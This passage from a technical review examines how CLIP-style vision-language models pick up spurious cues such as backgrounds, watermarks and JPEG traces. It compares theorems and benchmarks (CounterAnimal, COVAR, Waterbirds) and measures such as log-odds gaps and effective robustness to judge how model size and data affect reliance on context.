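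Li and colleagues found a spurious feature that remained after CLIP filtering. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark across the middle, apparently from the websites of carton factories. Adding a similar watermark to all of ImageNet's validation images reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from 76.1% to 49.4% but raised its accuracy on cartons by 40 points. LAION also contains images of watermarked cartons. Their captions can describe the images accurately, so a filter based on the similarity between image and caption is unlikely to remove them.

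The watermark also raised the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP models on cartons, by 12 points for a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M and by 16 for a larger ViT-H/14 trained on LAION-2B. The larger model was no less dependent on this cue, despite being trained on five times as much data from the same source. Changing the source while keeping the architecture and number of pairs the same changed how strongly the model responded to the watermark, but not the gain in accuracy. A ViT-L/14 trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs also gained 12 points on cartons, but the watermark raised the average probability it gave to the correct label by only 1.8 points, compared with 13.8 for the LAION-400M model.

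## What captions and labels teach a model about context

Filtering did not remove the watermark on cartons because the two do appear together on the web. More pretraining data can weaken an association like this by adding exceptions, but it can also introduce associations that a smaller dataset lacked. Which effect is larger depends on what the data contain and on what the training objective rewards.

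### How matching captions rewards context

CLIP's objective rewards matching images to captions and has no term for finding the object. Suppose that nearly all photographs captioned "polar bear" show snow:

1. Training raises the similarity between a photograph of a polar bear on snow and the caption "polar bear". Everything the encoder detects in the photograph can contribute to that similarity, including the snow.
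2. Training lowers the photograph's similarity to the other captions in the batch. Most of these belong to scenes without snow, so detecting snow helps to rule them out.
3. Photographs of ski resorts also show snow but have different captions, which weakens the link between snow and the words "polar bear". The link survives if the two occur together more often than chance would predict.
4. When the trained model classifies a new photograph, snow raises the score for "polar bear".

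Captions can encourage a model to use snow as a cue for polar bears, even if they never mention snow. Labels create a similar incentive, since snow also helps a classifier pick "polar bear" from 1,000 classes.

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures how much more often an object $x$ and a scene $z$ occur together than chance would predict:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(x,z) = \log \frac{p(x,z)}{p(x)\,p(z)}.$$

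Suppose 10,000 photographs include 100 of polar bears, 500 with snow and 90 with both. If polar bears and snow appeared independently, we would expect only five photographs with both, so their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the natural log of 18, or about 2.9. A dataset ten times as large with the same proportions has the same PMI, so more data of the same kind would not weaken the link.

Peng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Level Counterfactual Calibration for Debiased Zero-Shot Recognition*, split CLIP's score for a class $c$ into parts:

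$$S(c) \approx \langle \text{object}, c\rangle + \langle \text{scene}, c\rangle + \langle \text{object and scene together}, c\rangle.$$

They derive from CLIP's loss that training strengthens the last two terms most for objects and scenes that often occur together. For an unusual combination, the last term is small, so the answer depends on whether the object outweighs the scene. In a photo of a polar bear on grass, for example, the bear might favor "polar bear" over "brown bear" by 0.03 while the grass favors "brown bear" by 0.05, so the model answers "brown bear". The grass would not make it answer "teapot", because the bear counts so heavily against that label. This fits the finding that many CounterAnimal errors are confusions between similar animals.

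The scene term can also favor a class unrelated to the object. Agarwal and colleagues averaged CLIP's predictions over all images with the same background. With railway tracks in the background, CLIP predicted "locomotive" and "bullet train" even when the labelled object had nothing to do with trains.

### A theorem about strong spurious features

Wang and colleagues proved that an objective like CLIP's can make a model rely on a spurious feature. In their setup the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and an image and its caption both come from the same two numbers:

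$$z_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma^2_{\text{core}}), \qquad z_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu a, \sigma^2_{\text{spu}}).$$

The attribute $a$ equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. The core feature has strength 1 and the spurious feature has strength $\mu$. Both encoders are linear, and the loss is a simplified version of CLIP's. After training, an image's score for the prompt of class $\hat{y}$ is roughly proportional to

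$$\hat{y}\,\big[(1+\sigma^2_{\text{core}})\,z_{\text{core}} + c\,z_{\text{spu}}\big],$$

where $c$ is the covariance between the core and spurious features in the training data. The prompt describes only the object, but the spurious feature still affects the score because training has linked it to words for the object.

The theorem requires the spurious feature to be less noisy than the core feature, almost always aligned with the label, and strong enough that $\mu \ge (\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+2)/2$. The error on conflicting images, where $a \ne y$, is then at least

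$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+2-2\mu p}{\sqrt{(1+\sigma^2_{\text{core}})^2\sigma^2_{\text{core}}+(2\mu p-1)^2\sigma^2_{\text{spu}}}}\right),$$

apart from a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

With a core variance of 1, a spurious strength of 2, an alignment of 0.95 and a spurious standard deviation of 0.5, the numerator is $3-3.8=-0.8$ and the denominator is $\sqrt{4+1.96}\approx 2.44$. The ratio is about $-0.33$, which gives an error of 63%. A model that ignored the spurious feature would get 16% of these images wrong.

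The proof seems to contain a mistake. Under the stated setup, the covariance $c$ is $\mu(2p-1)$, or 1.8 in this example, but the proof uses $2\mu p-1$, or 2.8. It also gives the spurious feature a strength of 1 instead of $\mu$ on conflicting images. The two versions agree only when $\mu=1$. With consistent terms, the error in the example is about 77%, so the mistake doesn't weaken the conclusion.

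The theorem has no variable for model size. A larger encoder might detect animals more reliably, which would make the core feature stronger or less noisy, but the theorem takes the strength and noise of both features as given. It therefore neither predicts nor contradicts the smaller accuracy drops of larger CLIP models on CounterAnimal. More training pairs make the bound more exact but don't lower it, because the error depends on how often the two features agree. The setup also has only one core feature and one spurious feature, while a real animal has many parts that a model could recognize.

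### ColoredCOCO

Wang and colleagues tested the idea by fine-tuning two of OpenAI's CLIP models on ColoredCOCO, a dataset with nine classes of objects on colored backgrounds. In training, 80% of the images in each class had the background color assigned to that class, and the rest had one of ten other colors. In the harder test, each object appeared on a color assigned to a different class.

Researchers fine-tuned image encoders with CLIP's objective, using either captions that named only the object or captions that also named the background color. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same encoders on ordinary labels.

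| Image encoder | Training on ColoredCOCO | Usual colors (%) | Other classes' colors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None (zero-shot) | 69.7 | 68.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions with object | 95.7 | 0.8 |
| ResNet-50 | Captions with object and color | 94.1 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 94.4 | 5.3 |
| ViT-B/16 | None (zero-shot) | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions with object | 97.9 | 21.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | Captions with object and color | 97.1 | 1.7 |
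| ViT-B/16 | Labels | 94.8 | 1.3 |

Random guessing would score 11%, so most of the fine-tuned models did far worse than chance when the color belonged to another class. They had still learned something about the objects, because a classifier that used only color would score around 80% on the usual colors. The extreme result may come from the experiment's design. If the ten extra colors were distinct from the nine class colors, as the description suggests, no training image showed an object on another class's color. The models could then rely on color whenever it was a class color and on the object otherwise.

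This is good evidence that CLIP's objective doesn't automatically prevent reliance on spurious features. It is weaker evidence about pretraining, because the models lost less than two points before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues also chose the training settings by accuracy on the usual colors, which favors settings that lead the model to rely on color.

### When detailed captions help

Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, used the same simplified loss and almost the same model of the data but reached a more favorable conclusion. They argue that training with CLIP's objective can lead a model to rely more on the object than on the context if the captions are detailed enough.

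Their example is cows on grass, where the cows vary a lot in appearance and the grass varies little. A classifier trained on labels has the same target for every cow, so it favors grass as the steadier cue. CLIP has to match each photograph to its own caption, and the batch may contain captions of other cows. The cow's appearance helps tell those captions apart if they describe it, but the grass doesn't. In the formula for the score, this extra incentive to use the cow's appearance is the $\sigma^2_{\text{core}}$ in the weight on the core feature.

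The two papers' assumptions differ mainly in the strength of the spurious feature. Xue and colleagues set it equal to the core feature's strength, while Wang and colleagues require at least 1.5 times that strength when the core variance is 1. The table shows errors on conflicting images, calculated from the same numbers as before with the consistent form of the covariance.

| Captions | Error with spurious strength 1 (%) | Error with spurious strength 2 (%) |
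|---|---|---|
| Give only the class of the object | 46 | 97 |
| Describe the individual object | 30 | 77 |

Detailed captions reduce the error in both columns, but not enough at strength 2. Even at strength 1, the error is nearly twice the 16% of a model that ignores the spurious feature. The papers' conclusions are therefore compatible. Xue and colleagues compare CLIP with training on labels, and they cite a theorem by Sagawa and colleagues that training on labels gives an error of at least two-thirds on conflicting images. Wang and colleagues' theorem gives a high error for CLIP but doesn't include a comparison with training on labels.

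Xue and colleagues also describe how captions for one class can help a model learn about another. If every photograph labelled "tree" has green leaves, a classifier trained on those labels can't learn that trees may be bare. But if a photograph of a wolf has a bare tree in the background and the caption mentions the tree, CLIP can learn that trees and green leaves are separate things.

They prove that this works only if captions mention such incidental details often enough. Let $\alpha$ be the strength of the spurious feature relative to the core one, $\beta$ the relative strength of a feature when it appears incidentally in another class, and $2m$ the number of classes. The model is perfectly accurate if captions mention each incidental feature with a probability above

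$$\frac{1}{\beta^2(m-1)}\left(\alpha^2\,\frac{1+\beta}{1-\beta} - 1\right),$$

and at most 50% accurate if the probability is lower. With 202 classes and $\beta = 0.5$, the threshold is 8% when the spurious feature is as strong as the core one and 44% when it is twice as strong. At three times the strength it exceeds 100%, so no captions would be detailed enough.

A test with handwritten digits supports the claim about detail. The task was to tell digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9. In training, 99.5% of the low digits had blue backgrounds and 99.5% of the high digits had red ones. CLIP-style training was more robust than training on labels, but only when the simulated captions were specific about the digit. Naming the exact shade of the background in the captions made little difference, as the theory predicts.

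This helps explain the result on ColoredCOCO, where all captions for a class described the object in the same words. Under Xue and colleagues' theory, such captions offer little advantage over labels. Wang and colleagues also tested "perfect" captions, which gave the digit and color of each image as an error-free code, and again found no advantage. Those captions did not describe how examples of the same digit differed, so the test doesn't refute the argument about detail.

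Xue and colleagues trained small networks on top of fixed encoders, using photographs and captions from MSCOCO and Conceptual Captions. Replacing the captions with plain labels made the models less robust on six variants of ImageNet. This conflicts with Fang and colleagues' finding that language contributes little to CLIP's robustness. However, the evidence is limited because models trained with CLIP's loss were less accurate on ordinary images than those trained on labels, so the two groups were about equally accurate on the variants. The variants also test many changes other than background.

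*From What to How* gives some independent support. It found that CLIP was better than linear classifiers at telling images of a class from images that contained only the class's spurious features, but much worse at handling text printed in images and ambiguous words such as "crane", which can mean a bird or a machine. Captions may therefore reduce some misleading cues while adding others that come from language.

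### Co-occurrence in web data

Both theories treat co-occurrence as a given number. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) measured it in the captions of LAION-400M and compared it with the errors of CLIP models trained on that dataset. They calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) of each pair among 21,718 common words.

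They then used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures, each showing an object from an ImageNet class and another item, such as a muffin with a rifle. A CLIP ViT-B/32 had to name the ImageNet object. Its accuracy rose with the PMI of the two words, with a correlation of 0.97. It was 14 points higher for the 5% of pictures with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest. PMI adjusts for how common each word is, so the model was not simply failing on rare objects.

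Larger models trained on the same dataset did little better. The gap was 14.8 points for the smallest of four models and 13.4 for the largest. This comparison isolates the effect of size better than most because the training data stayed the same, although the largest model comes from a different family. It suggests that a larger encoder learns much the same associations from the same captions.

The generated pictures could explain part of the gap, because an image generator also learns from web data and may draw unusual combinations badly. Qu and Xie therefore pasted small pictures of other items onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each photograph. The correlation was weaker, at 0.75, but a 10-point gap remained.

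Fine-tuning CLIP on pasted photographs cut that gap to one point on new pasted photographs but barely changed the results on the fully generated pictures. The model had therefore probably learned to ignore pasted items rather than to distinguish objects in general from the things that appear with them.

The effect carries over to chat models. Qu and Xie trained versions of LLaVA-1.5 on top of the four CLIP encoders, and in each version accuracy on questions about images rose with the PMI of the words involved. On open-ended questions, the gap fell only from 15.8 points with the smallest encoder to 14.0 with the largest. When the correct answer was "yes", the model was also more likely to give it if the words in the question often occurred together. Co-occurrence in LAION also predicted the errors of a LLaVA model that used OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data. Separate web datasets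 seem to share many associations, which may be one reason that changing the data source doesn't remove them.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, tested how well CLIP models matched photographs with captions when the objects had each appeared in the pretraining data, but never in that combination. When searching for an image from its caption, the models did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. How often each individual object appeared in the pretraining data was enough to predict their success. Wiedemer and colleagues conclude that CLIP learns to recognize objects independently of each other.

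The two studies measured different things. A long caption usually names several objects in a photograph, and all of them help a search find the right match. In Qu and Xie's test, only one object was the right answer, and the other could mislead the model. Wiedemer and colleagues also counted a search as successful if the right image was among the top ten, so their measure could miss small changes in ranking. They called a combination "new" if no pretraining caption named all the objects in it. But captions often leave out background objects, so the model could still have trained on photographs that showed the objects together and learned to associate them. CLIP may therefore recognize each object separately, while the objects that usually appear with it still affect CLIP's first choice.

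*SPELUNKA*, the framework for finding unanticipated associations, starts from the model and not from the captions:

1. A captioning model describes every image in a collection, and a language model extracts the things mentioned.
2. The model under test ranks the images by similarity to a query, such as "person".
3. The framework compares how often each thing appears in the top-ranked images with how often it appears in the whole collection.

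In a collection of faces, smiling was 12.3 percentage points more common than average among the images that AIMv2, a vision model from Apple, ranked highest for "person". Among the images ranked highest by a CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, it was 8.7 points less common than average. In a second collection of faces, 14 of 15 such associations went in the same direction as in the first. The exception was CLIP's association with smiling, which may therefore depend on the collection.

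These results show that associations extend well beyond backgrounds and differ between models, but the framework can't trace them to pretraining data. Its findings also depend on the captioning model. The paper proves that caption errors don't reverse the direction of an association as long as the captioning model detects each thing better than chance. The proof assumes that error rates are the same in the top-ranked images as in the rest, which may not hold if the captioning model has similar associations.

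*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) presents a method meant to remove links between objects and their usual contexts after training. One version trains a model not to report an object when only its usual context is present, while preserving the model's answers on images that show the object without that context. The method reduced such errors in most tests, which included CLIP and chat models with seven to nine billion parameters.

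### Camera and compression traces

Some spurious features are invisible to people. Saving a photograph as a JPEG file leaves slight patterns in its pixels, and so do the camera and its settings. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) found in *Invisible Shortcuts* that vision models learn these patterns when they correlate with particular labels or captions. In web photographs, for example, pictures of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

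Cramér's V, which is 0 for unrelated categories and 1 for a perfect match, was 0.047 between labels and JPEG settings in ImageNet-1k and 0.067 in ImageNet-21k. Both values are low, but models pretrained on ImageNet-21k were consistently more sensitive to JPEG traces.

Stojnić and colleagues measured sensitivity to JPEG compression by classifying each test image according to the most similar labelled images. In one condition, images of the correct class had the same JPEG settings as the test image, and images of other classes had different ones. In the other, images of the wrong classes shared its settings. A model unaffected by compression would be equally accurate in both, so the difference in accuracy measures how much the compression traces interfere.

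Ghosal and Li found that fine-tuned models depended less on backgrounds after pretraining on ImageNet-21k than on ImageNet-1k. The same change of dataset therefore seems to reduce reliance on backgrounds while increasing another kind of reliance. But the two datasets differ in much more than JPEG settings, so we can't tell from this comparison whether the stronger link caused the greater sensitivity.

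Controlled experiments provide stronger evidence. Stojnić and colleagues assigned one of 22 combinations of JPEG settings to each ImageNet-1k class. They recompressed a chosen share of each class's images with its assigned settings and the rest with random settings, then trained a ResNet-50. The model became more sensitive to JPEG settings as that share rose. Accuracy on the original test images fell noticeably when the link between class and settings was strong. The models also became better at detecting traces of resizing and camera make, which the experiment had not linked to the labels.

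Captions had a similar effect. Stojnić and colleagues drew three sets of 6.4 million image-text pairs from a cleaned version of LAION-2B and trained models on each with CLIP's loss. The association between caption topics and camera settings, measured by Cramér's V, was 0.396, 0.255 and 0.166 in the three sets. Models trained on the set with the strongest association consistently showed the most interference from camera traces. The set with the weakest association tended to produce the least interference, and the model trained on it was also best at recognizing objects. Because the sets were the same size, the differences came from their composition.

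Randomly changing colors, blurring images and converting some to grayscale are common training techniques, and they greatly reduced sensitivity to both compression and camera traces. DINOv2 uses them and is among the least sensitive of the widely used models. The same techniques also raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which contains artworks and other renditions, and from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches. They suit faint traces because blurring can erase those while leaving the object recognizable, but they can't remove a visible background such as the snow behind a polar bear.

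Stojnić and colleagues also corrected models after pretraining by keeping each encoder fixed and adding a linear layer, which they trained to hide JPEG settings from a classifier while changing the embeddings as little as possible. The layer reduced sensitivity in models trained on captions, on labels and on images alone, including sensitivity to traces it had not been trained to hide. By contrast, Li and colleagues had found that reducing reliance on one visible cue could increase reliance on another. With the added layer, accuracy on ordinary images stayed the same or rose slightly. On harder variants of ImageNet, it helped most for the models that had been most sensitive, including CLIP, but sometimes lowered the accuracy of DINOv2.

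## What the benchmarks measure, and why their scaling results conflict

On CounterAnimal, Wang and colleagues found that larger CLIP models had smaller accuracy drops, while five times as much LAION data made little difference. On UrbanCars, Sarridis and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose with data size but had no detectable relationship with model size. The two studies tested some of the same models, so the conflict must come partly from what they measured and partly from the other models they included.

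### Drops, log-odds and error ratios

The easy-hard drop is a difference between two accuracies, and such differences tend to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%. Suppose an unusual background lowers the correct label's score by the same amount in every photograph. The model's answer changes only where the correct label was narrowly ahead. A more accurate model has fewer of these narrow leads, so the background causes fewer errors even if it affects the model's scores just as much.

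Log-odds are one way to adjust for this. The log-odds of an accuracy $p$ are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p},$$

which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about 4.6 at 99%. If the correct label's lead over its rivals follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve much like the normal one), then cutting every lead by a fixed amount lowers the log-odds by a fixed amount, whatever the starting accuracy. Another option is to divide the error rate on hard photographs by the error rate on easy ones.

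The table applies all three measures to the CLIP models trained on LAION-2B. The log-odds and ratios are calculations from Wang and colleagues' accuracies.

| Model | CounterAnimal: drop (points) | CounterAnimal: log-odds gap | CounterAnimal: hard errors ÷ easy errors | CounterAnimal-I: log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 20.0 | 0.88 | 1.75 | 0.70 |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.0 | 0.86 | 1.90 | 0.78 |
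| ViT-H/14 | 12.6 | 0.79 | 1.88 | 0.74 |
| ViT-G/14 | 13.5 | 0.87 | 2.02 | 0.93 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 10.6 | 0.75 | 1.85 | 0.80 |

From the smallest model to the largest, the drop nearly halves, the log-odds gap falls by only 15%, and the error ratio rises slightly. If ViT-bigG had the same log-odds gap as ViT-B/16, its drop would be 13.0 points. We would therefore expect about three-quarters of the reduction in the drop from better animal recognition alone.

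On CounterAnimal-I, where an ImageNet model selected the photographs, the log-odds gap rises with model size. The average gap over both datasets is almost the same for ViT-B/16 (0.79) and ViT-bigG (0.77).

The best measure depends on the question. Someone deploying a model will care that ViT-B/16 makes about 20 more mistakes per 100 photographs when the background is unusual, and ViT-bigG about 11 more. The log-odds are a better guide to whether the larger model gives less weight to the background, although they depend on an assumption about how the leads are distributed. They also come from accuracies averaged over 45 animals, and gaps for individual animals could behave differently.

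The choice matters even more for data size. Wang and colleagues tested two ViT-B/32 models trained on DataComp subsets of very different sizes:

| Training data | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | Drop (points) | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million pairs | 25.9 | 11.7 | 14.3 | 0.98 |
| 1.4 billion pairs | 76.0 | 53.7 | 22.2 | 1.00 |

Judged by the drop, a hundred times more data made the model worse. Judged by accuracy on hard photographs, which is closer to what WGA measures, it made the model far better. The log-odds gap hardly moved. A model trained on 1.4 million pairs had almost no drop at all, because it recognized almost nothing. (The models with less data also trained for a much shorter time, so this isn't a pure test of data size.)

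### Effective robustness

Comparing models that are equally accurate on easy photographs avoids the need to choose a scale. Three ViT-B/16 models score between 73.1% and 73.2% on CounterAnimal's easy photographs. On the hard ones, the model trained on LAION-400M scores 52.2%, the one trained on LAION-2B scores 53.2%, and the one trained on OpenAI's data scores 56.6%. So the source of the data still matters more than the amount in this comparison.

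The effect of model size is harder to isolate by comparing models with similar scores on easy photographs. From smallest to largest, a DFN ViT-B/16, an OpenAI ViT-L/14 and a LAION-2B ViT-H/14 all score 85% to 86% on easy photographs, and 70.6%, 70.3% and 73.1% on hard ones. The largest model leads by about 2.5 points, but the middle one does no better than the smallest. All three also have different training data.

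*Effective robustness* extends this comparison to models whose accuracies don't match. Researchers take a set of reference models and fit a curve $\beta$ that predicts accuracy on the difficult test from accuracy on the ordinary one. They often fit it on a log-odds or similar scale, on which the relationship is closer to a straight line. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats the prediction:

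$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_{\text{hard}}(f) - \beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_{\text{easy}}(f)\big).$$

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), one CLIP model scored 68.3% on ImageNet and 44.8% on sketches of the same classes. An ImageNet-trained model with the same ImageNet accuracy would be expected to score about 14% on the sketches, so the CLIP model's effective robustness was about 31 points.

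*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) measured effective robustness to spurious features in 89 models. For each ImageNet class, it used accuracy on the ten validation images with the strongest spurious cues to predict accuracy on the ten with the weakest. CLIP's effective robustness fell considerably after the researchers used ImageNet to train a linear classifier on top of its image encoder. The encoder did not change, so the score depends on the classifier as well as on the features.

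Wang and colleagues also calculated effective robustness on CounterAnimal and reached the same conclusions as with the drop. However, a score of zero means only that a model is typical of the reference models, which may all rely heavily on the background. If larger models improve on easy and hard photographs exactly as the curve predicts, their effective robustness does not increase, even though they make fewer mistakes on both.

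### Removing the background

None of these calculations can show whether the background caused the drop. Removing the background is a more direct test. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* used a segmentation model to outline the objects in each picture, then replaced everything outside the chosen outline with gray and enlarged what was left. On CounterAnimal, this removed less than half of the drop for OpenAI's ViT-L/14.

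For some other models it removed almost nothing. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp still had a gap of about 10 points, and a ViT-H/14 trained on DFN-5B had one of about 6. For these two models, the rest of the drop probably comes from differences in pose, distance or visibility. This is some of the better evidence that models trained on filtered data rely less on backgrounds, because it doesn't count the whole drop as reliance on them.

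However, the test relies on the correct label, which a classifier in real use doesn't have. To find the animal, the researchers picked the outline that gave that label the highest probability. This method picked something other than the bird in five of 100 sampled Waterbirds images. Gray cutouts are also unusual images, and enlarging the animal can help even a model that ignores backgrounds.

### Which errors the background causes

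Agarwal and colleagues looked for the source of each individual error with the attribution method described earlier, which blocks the model's attention to one cluster of patches at a time. They used seven clusters per image, and found that the results were stable for anything from three to ten. They convert the fall in similarity for each cluster, $s - s_k$, into a share of the evidence:

$$w_k = \frac{s - s_k}{\sum_j (s - s_j)}.$$

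To check that the attribution maps identify regions the model depends on, they deleted the highest-ranked pixels step by step. Accuracy fell faster than with any other attribution method they tested.

Agarwal and colleagues then examined the errors of a ViT-B/16 on CounterAnimal. The model misclassified 32.1% of the easy photographs and 46.6% of the hard ones, but the background was the main source of only 6.2% of the errors on easy photographs and 7.3% of those on hard ones. In 60.4% of the errors, the model confused similar-looking animals. They conclude that a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of reliance on the background.

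The shares are similar, but the model made more errors on hard photographs. Multiplying each share by the corresponding error rate gives background-driven errors on 2.0% of easy photographs and 3.4% of hard ones. That is a substantial relative increase, but it accounts for only 1.4 of the 14.5 points between the two error rates, or about a tenth. By contrast, removing the background eliminated over 40% of the drop for ViT-L/14.

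The two tests used different models, but there is another likely reason for the discrepancy. The attribution method explains the similarity to the label that the model chose, not the reason that this label beat the correct one. The earlier example of a polar bear on grass shows how much this can matter. The contributions below are invented:

| Part of the picture | Similarity to "polar bear" | Similarity to "brown bear" |
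|---|---|---|
| Bear | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Grass | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Total | 0.19 | 0.21 |

The bear contributes 0.15 of the 0.21 for "brown bear", so the method attributes the error to the object and counts it as a confusion between similar animals. But without the grass, the model would have answered "polar bear". So an error can depend on the background without being background-driven by Agarwal and colleagues' definition. Their 7% is best read as the share of errors in which the background is the main contributor. The share in which the background changes the answer could be much larger.

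It also matters which layers are masked. Agarwal and colleagues' main paper describes blocking attention in every encoder layer, while the supplement describes blocking it only in the final one. By the final layer, patches have already exchanged information, so the patches that cover the bear may also carry information about the grass. Blocking only that layer would attribute some of the grass's influence to the bear.

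### COVAR

CounterAnimal has only two backgrounds per animal and no control over how the animal appears, so Agarwal and colleagues built a larger test called COVAR. They took 50 ImageNet photographs of each of 33 classes, including zebras, submarines and dishwashers. They used Emu2, an image-editing model, to place every object on the same 20 backgrounds, such as a railway track, a snowy landscape and a living room, which produced 33,000 images. They then made 11 altered versions of each image by changing the object's size or viewpoint, or by flipping, rotating, shifting or cropping the picture, bringing the total to 396,000.

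A ViT-B/16 was on average 23.8 points less accurate on the new backgrounds than on the original photographs. Accuracy fell little or not at all for chimpanzees, sea anemones and warplanes, but by more than 50 points for alligator lizards, slugs and water ouzels.

Agarwal and colleagues tested 18 models and reported what share of each model's errors was background-driven. That share can rise because a model makes fewer errors of other kinds, so it isn't suitable for comparing models of different accuracy. The table instead gives background-driven errors as a percentage of all images, which is each model's share multiplied by its error rate.

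| Model and pretraining data | Accuracy, changed background (%) | Background-driven errors, changed background (% of images) | Accuracy, small object (%) | Background-driven errors, small object (% of images) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 52.2 | 7.5 | 25.0 | 25.4 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 56.5 | 7.4 | 28.3 | 21.6 |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 59.7 | 6.8 | 30.1 | 24.8 |
| ViT-H/14, LAION-2B | 60.2 | 6.5 | 31.0 | 23.3 |
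| ViT-bigG/14, LAION-2B | 61.6 | 6.8 | 33.5 | 21.7 |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 55.8 | 10.4 | 24.2 | 38.4 |
| ViT-B/16, DataComp | 55.7 | 6.3 | 27.2 | 22.2 |
| ViT-L/14, DataComp | 62.2 | 5.9 | 32.6 | 20.4 |
| ViT-L/14, DFN-2B | 59.1 | 6.4 | 31.1 | 20.4 |

Model size makes almost no difference when only the background changes. The LAION-2B models make background-driven errors on 6.5% to 6.8% of images, and the gap between the two OpenAI models is just as small. Larger models do better when the object is small, by about three points between the LAION-2B ViT-L and ViT-bigG and by nearly four between the OpenAI models.

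Agarwal and colleagues conclude that scaling alone can't remove reliance on the background and that curated data reduce it. The calculation supports the first claim, although larger models do somewhat better with small objects. It modestly supports the second. Among ViT-L/14 models, those trained on DataComp and DFN made fewer background-driven errors in both conditions than those trained on LAION-2B or OpenAI's data. For small objects, switching from LAION-2B to either filtered dataset helped slightly more than switching from ViT-L to ViT-bigG.

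Patch size can matter more than either. With DataComp, going from 32-pixel to 16-pixel patches cut background-driven errors from 38.4% of images to 22.2% when the object was small. Agarwal and colleagues made objects smaller by using the image generator Stable Diffusion to extend the scene by a factor of up to eight. If that factor applies to the width, a picture that filled 224 pixels shrinks to 28 at the maximum, which is less than one 32-pixel patch. A model that can hardly detect the object has to rely mostly on the surroundings, and a person might guess from them too. The small-object results therefore reflect poor visibility as well as misplaced reliance on the background.

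COVAR's main weakness is that its images are generated. In one study, 41 participants gave the edited images 4.86 out of 5 for preserving the object, but that rating doesn't cover whether the lighting, edges or scene looked natural. Some of the 23.8-point loss could come from the editing itself. Redrawing each object on its usual background would have shown how much. Comparisons between models are more reliable because every model saw the same images, although these all derive from only 1,650 photographs.

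The other automated steps have smaller effects. The segmentation model's masks had an average overlap of 0.93 with the existing outlines for 12,419 ImageNet images. But the model was told to mask all foreground objects, so an error caused by a bucket beside an animal counts as foreground-driven. COVAR's count of background-driven errors therefore leaves out errors caused by misleading objects, even though such objects are one of the two spurious cues in UrbanCars. GPT-4o's judgments matter less for the question of model size. GPT-4o received two class names, such as "siamang" and "chimpanzee", and decided whether the classes look alike. A mistake would change the share of confusions between similar classes but not the share of background-driven errors.

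### What Waterbirds measures

Waterbirds has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its pasted birds look artificial, with hard edges and sometimes the wrong lighting or scale, but the background does cause most of the errors. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 reached 83.6% worst-group accuracy on the full images and 96.7% on images with the background removed using the dataset's own outlines. About four-fifths of the worst group's errors disappeared, though enlarging the bird may have helped.

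Attribution results on the same dataset are less clear-cut. Agarwal and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one, TextSpan, on misclassified Waterbirds images. On average, their maps placed 0.164 of the attention on the background, compared with 0.042 for TextSpan's. They present this as evidence that their method better detects reliance on the background, but it also means that estimates of that reliance can differ by a factor of about four depending on the method.

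Wrong labels would limit the scores in another way. If 3% of the birds in a group had the wrong label, a perfect model would score 97%, and a difference of a point or two between the best models would mean little. The 96.7% result means there can be few random labelling errors in that model's worst group, but it is weaker evidence that no species was consistently assigned to the wrong type. The researchers prompted CLIP with species names and then sorted the species into land and sea birds. If they used the dataset's own division, CLIP would still be marked correct when it identified a misplaced species.

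Images seen in pretraining are a bigger concern when comparing models pretrained on different amounts of data, because larger datasets are more likely to contain the photographs from which a benchmark took its objects. A model trained on a particular photograph of a gull may recognize that gull on any background, which would look like reduced reliance on context.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured how much such overlap matters for variants of ImageNet. LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the images in a test set of sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP's accuracy was up to 69% on sketches with near-duplicates in LAION-400M and 35% on those with no similar image there.

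The researchers then removed 8.3 million images from a training set of 201 million, so that no remaining image resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's own images did. When CLIP was retrained on the remaining images, its accuracy on sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For four of the other five test sets, the same procedure removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy by less than 1% relative to the original. Close matches therefore explain only a small part of CLIP's success on these tests.

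However, their procedure kept most other sketches in the training set. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) removed all sketches and other renditions, leaving 57 million natural photographs. CLIP models trained on these photographs did much worse on renditions. The success of earlier CLIP models had depended on training with many renditions, even if not with near-copies of the test images.

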